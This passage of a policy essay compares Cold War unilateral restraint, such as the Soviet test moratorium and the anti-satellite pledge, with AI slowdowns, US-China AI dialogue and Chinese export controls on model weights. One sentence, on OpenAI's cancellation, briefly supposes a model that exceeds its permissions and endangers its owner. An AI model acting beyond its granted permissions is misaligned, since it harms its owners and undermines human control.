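In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that nobody could properly verify a ban, and that American weapons needed testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests during it, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

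By Osgood's standards this was close to an ideal offer. Gorbachev announced it in public, kept it going for a year and a half, and chose something that seismographs could largely check. It failed mainly because the American government wanted to go on testing. Still, as a by-product of the halt, the Soviet Union in 1986 let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near its main test site, which weakened the claim that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev also won a good deal of admiration in the West, and Larson and Shevchenko had called his foreign policy a "shortcut to greatness" in an earlier article. The admiration doesn't seem to have stopped any American tests.

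In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Canada soon made the same pledge, and more than 30 other countries followed. That December, the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9.

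Russia, China and India, the only other countries that had ever destroyed a satellite this way, did not join the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Most of the countries that did join had no such missile, so they gave up nothing. The United States gave up little, because it could keep its missiles and had more satellites at risk from debris than any other country. None of the three holdouts destroyed a satellite in the next two years, but such tests had always been rare.

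### What made others follow

These cases suggest that announcing a step and inviting a response isn't enough to make a rival follow. Other countries followed when they had little to give up, which is why many joined the satellite pledge but few of them mattered to it. The country with the most to give up made its own decision each time. Reagan wanted to keep testing despite Soviet restraint, and the Soviet military wanted to keep its biological weapons despite American restraint.

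Perhaps surprisingly, the United States refused to join a halt that others could largely check, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty that nobody could check. A government gives up less by signing a promise it can secretly break, so such promises are easier to get but less valuable.

Promises about AI also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether a laboratory has published a model's weights, so a promise not to publish them would resemble the halt in nuclear tests. A promise to train models more slowly, which outsiders can hardly check, would be more like the ban on germ weapons.

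The three steps also differed in how much their value depended on the rival. Nixon's decision made sense even if the Soviet Union cheated. Gorbachev's halt in nuclear testing gave the Soviet Union much less when the United States kept testing. OpenAI's cancellation resembles Nixon's decision, since a model that exceeds its permissions endangers its owner whatever Moonshot does. A long unilateral slowdown is closer to Gorbachev's halt.

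### Beijing's answer to American pacing

Amodei's September essay met some of Osgood's conditions. Anthropic made a public commitment before anyone else and invited others to follow. But Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington for tighter chip controls on China, as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese readers therefore saw the invitation to slow down alongside a plan to keep China behind.

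Beijing responded within two days. The Foreign Ministry called the warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports. According to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU*, the editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The description is hostile but close to what he proposed, since he wants the lead to be as large as possible until there is an agreement.

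Three days later, Global Times quoted Chinese experts who saw little difference between Amodei and his American opponents. They thought both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

It's hard to tell how much of this was sincere. Chinese state media might well have attacked an essay that didn't mention chips, and Gorbachev's offer shows that a rival can reject a much cleaner proposal. Chinese officials didn't deny the danger, either. On the day of the editorial, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "security barrier" around AI, according to 14ymedio. Still, the chip controls gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the essay. Amodei may be right that the United States needs the controls, but he can't expect China to see them as a friendly gesture.

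### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments were meanwhile holding talks on AI safety. They had planned these before the essay appeared, so the essay didn't prompt them. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges before the September summit as candid and constructive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the summit's main result. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

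In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November.

At that meeting Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed AI should never make major military decisions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent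 says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

This is a modest response to restraint. Neither country is known to have given up anything it was doing. Outsiders can't easily check how an army uses software, so the agreement has much the same weakness as the ban on germ weapons. None of this limits how fast laboratories train models or when they release them. The exchange on testing could be more useful. If both governments measured models' hacking ability the same way, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous enough to hold back.

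The United States was also applying pressure. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Osgood wanted countries to keep their defences while they made offers, but he would very likely have opposed tightening a restriction so close to the meeting.

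### When China holds back

China faces the same question over its open-weight models. The Wire China reports that in a July speech, Xi urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and also warned about how AI was advancing.

In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a model that reached any one of these thresholds:

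- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including ability, safety and volume of use

By 20 October, the largest released Chinese models had used only about a fifth of that computing power, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a broad category in Chinese law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the proposed ban on exporting AI for malicious code would cover only technology able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

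The draft could end the release of China's best open models, but it leaves companies considerable room to keep supplying models abroad. It doesn't cover foreign customers who send requests to a model on a company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the Commerce Ministry said anything already public would be exempt and new open-source releases could get automatic licences. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes these licences as immediate approval once a company files.

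Later events support the milder reading. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the draft appeared. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may be meant to cover open releases too. If so, Beijing would know about releases in advance and could later refuse a licence.

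Chinese companies have also begun to hold back on their own, as with Moonshot's filtering and Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

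The evidence that Chinese laboratories were responding to American restraint is weak. Ding and Anderson link the changes to the proposed export ban. But fear of regulation can't explain everything, because Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before releasing its weights in August, before the ban. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview may have made such precautions seem more normal. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, offers the less charitable explanation that Beijing sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. In that case, it wants to keep the ability for itself rather than reduce the danger.

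If China did stop publishing its best weights, leakage might undo less of the benefit than it does when an American company holds back. A hacker who wants an unsupervised model couldn't switch to the best American ones, because those run on their owners' servers. He would have to use older Chinese weights or a weaker American open model. Suppose a new Chinese model would do $10 of harm per criminal use and the best remaining open model $2. Even if every criminal switched, only 20% of the avoided harm would return. This advantage depends on Chinese laboratories being ahead in open models, and would disappear if an American company published an equally capable one.

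The loss of position could be larger. Some users would pay for access to the closed Chinese model, but those who need to run a model on their own machines might turn to American open models. China has also presented open source as a way of sharing AI with the rest of the world, a claim that would be harder to make if it kept its models to itself. An opinion piece in Global Times predicts that the country's open models and manufacturing will earn it "the standing it deserves" in shaping the rules of AI. A Chinese official could oppose closing the weights because Americans would fill the gap, which is David Sacks's argument with the countries reversed.

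### Is lost status a harm in itself?

People enjoy living in a country that others admire, and governments spend a lot of money on this, so status is presumably worth something. But rank is relative. If China moves up a place because an American company waits, the United States moves down one, and the gain and loss roughly cancel out for the world. Preventing an attack on a hospital, by contrast, is a gain with no matching loss elsewhere. An American government might reasonably care about its own rank, but that is a weak reason for anyone else to accept more danger.

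Countries compete less over status earned through good conduct. Dozens of countries could take credit for the satellite pledge without taking it from one another. If people came to admire careful AI development in the same way, a country could gain standing by adopting it even if others had done so first.

Status matters mostly because of what it leads to. A government that admires Chinese AI may build its public services on it or support China's position when countries negotiate rules. These effects can last much longer than a lead on a leaderboard. Edelman cites 5G mobile networks, where the United States invested heavily but, in his account, still lost out because of standards, manufacturing and earlier underinvestment. He thinks the important question is who spreads AI through their economy rather than who wins the "blue ribbon" for the best model. Kyle Chan says in the same discussion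 that China is already more interested in using AI everywhere than in being first to human-level AI.

If they are right, a country that delays one model by a few months loses some attention and very little influence. It could lose much more by repeatedly cutting off foreign customers, because those customers would choose other suppliers and other standards. But an estimate that already includes the lost customers and the lost influence over rules would count those losses twice if it also listed them as lost status.

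Leaders may still react badly to losing prestige, whatever it is worth. Americans went to the Moon because they feared Soviet prestige, and the program was expensive but mostly harmless. If a Chinese model topped the rankings, a president who sees AI as a race could tell American laboratories to hurry, and they might then cut the safety work that the delay was meant to allow.
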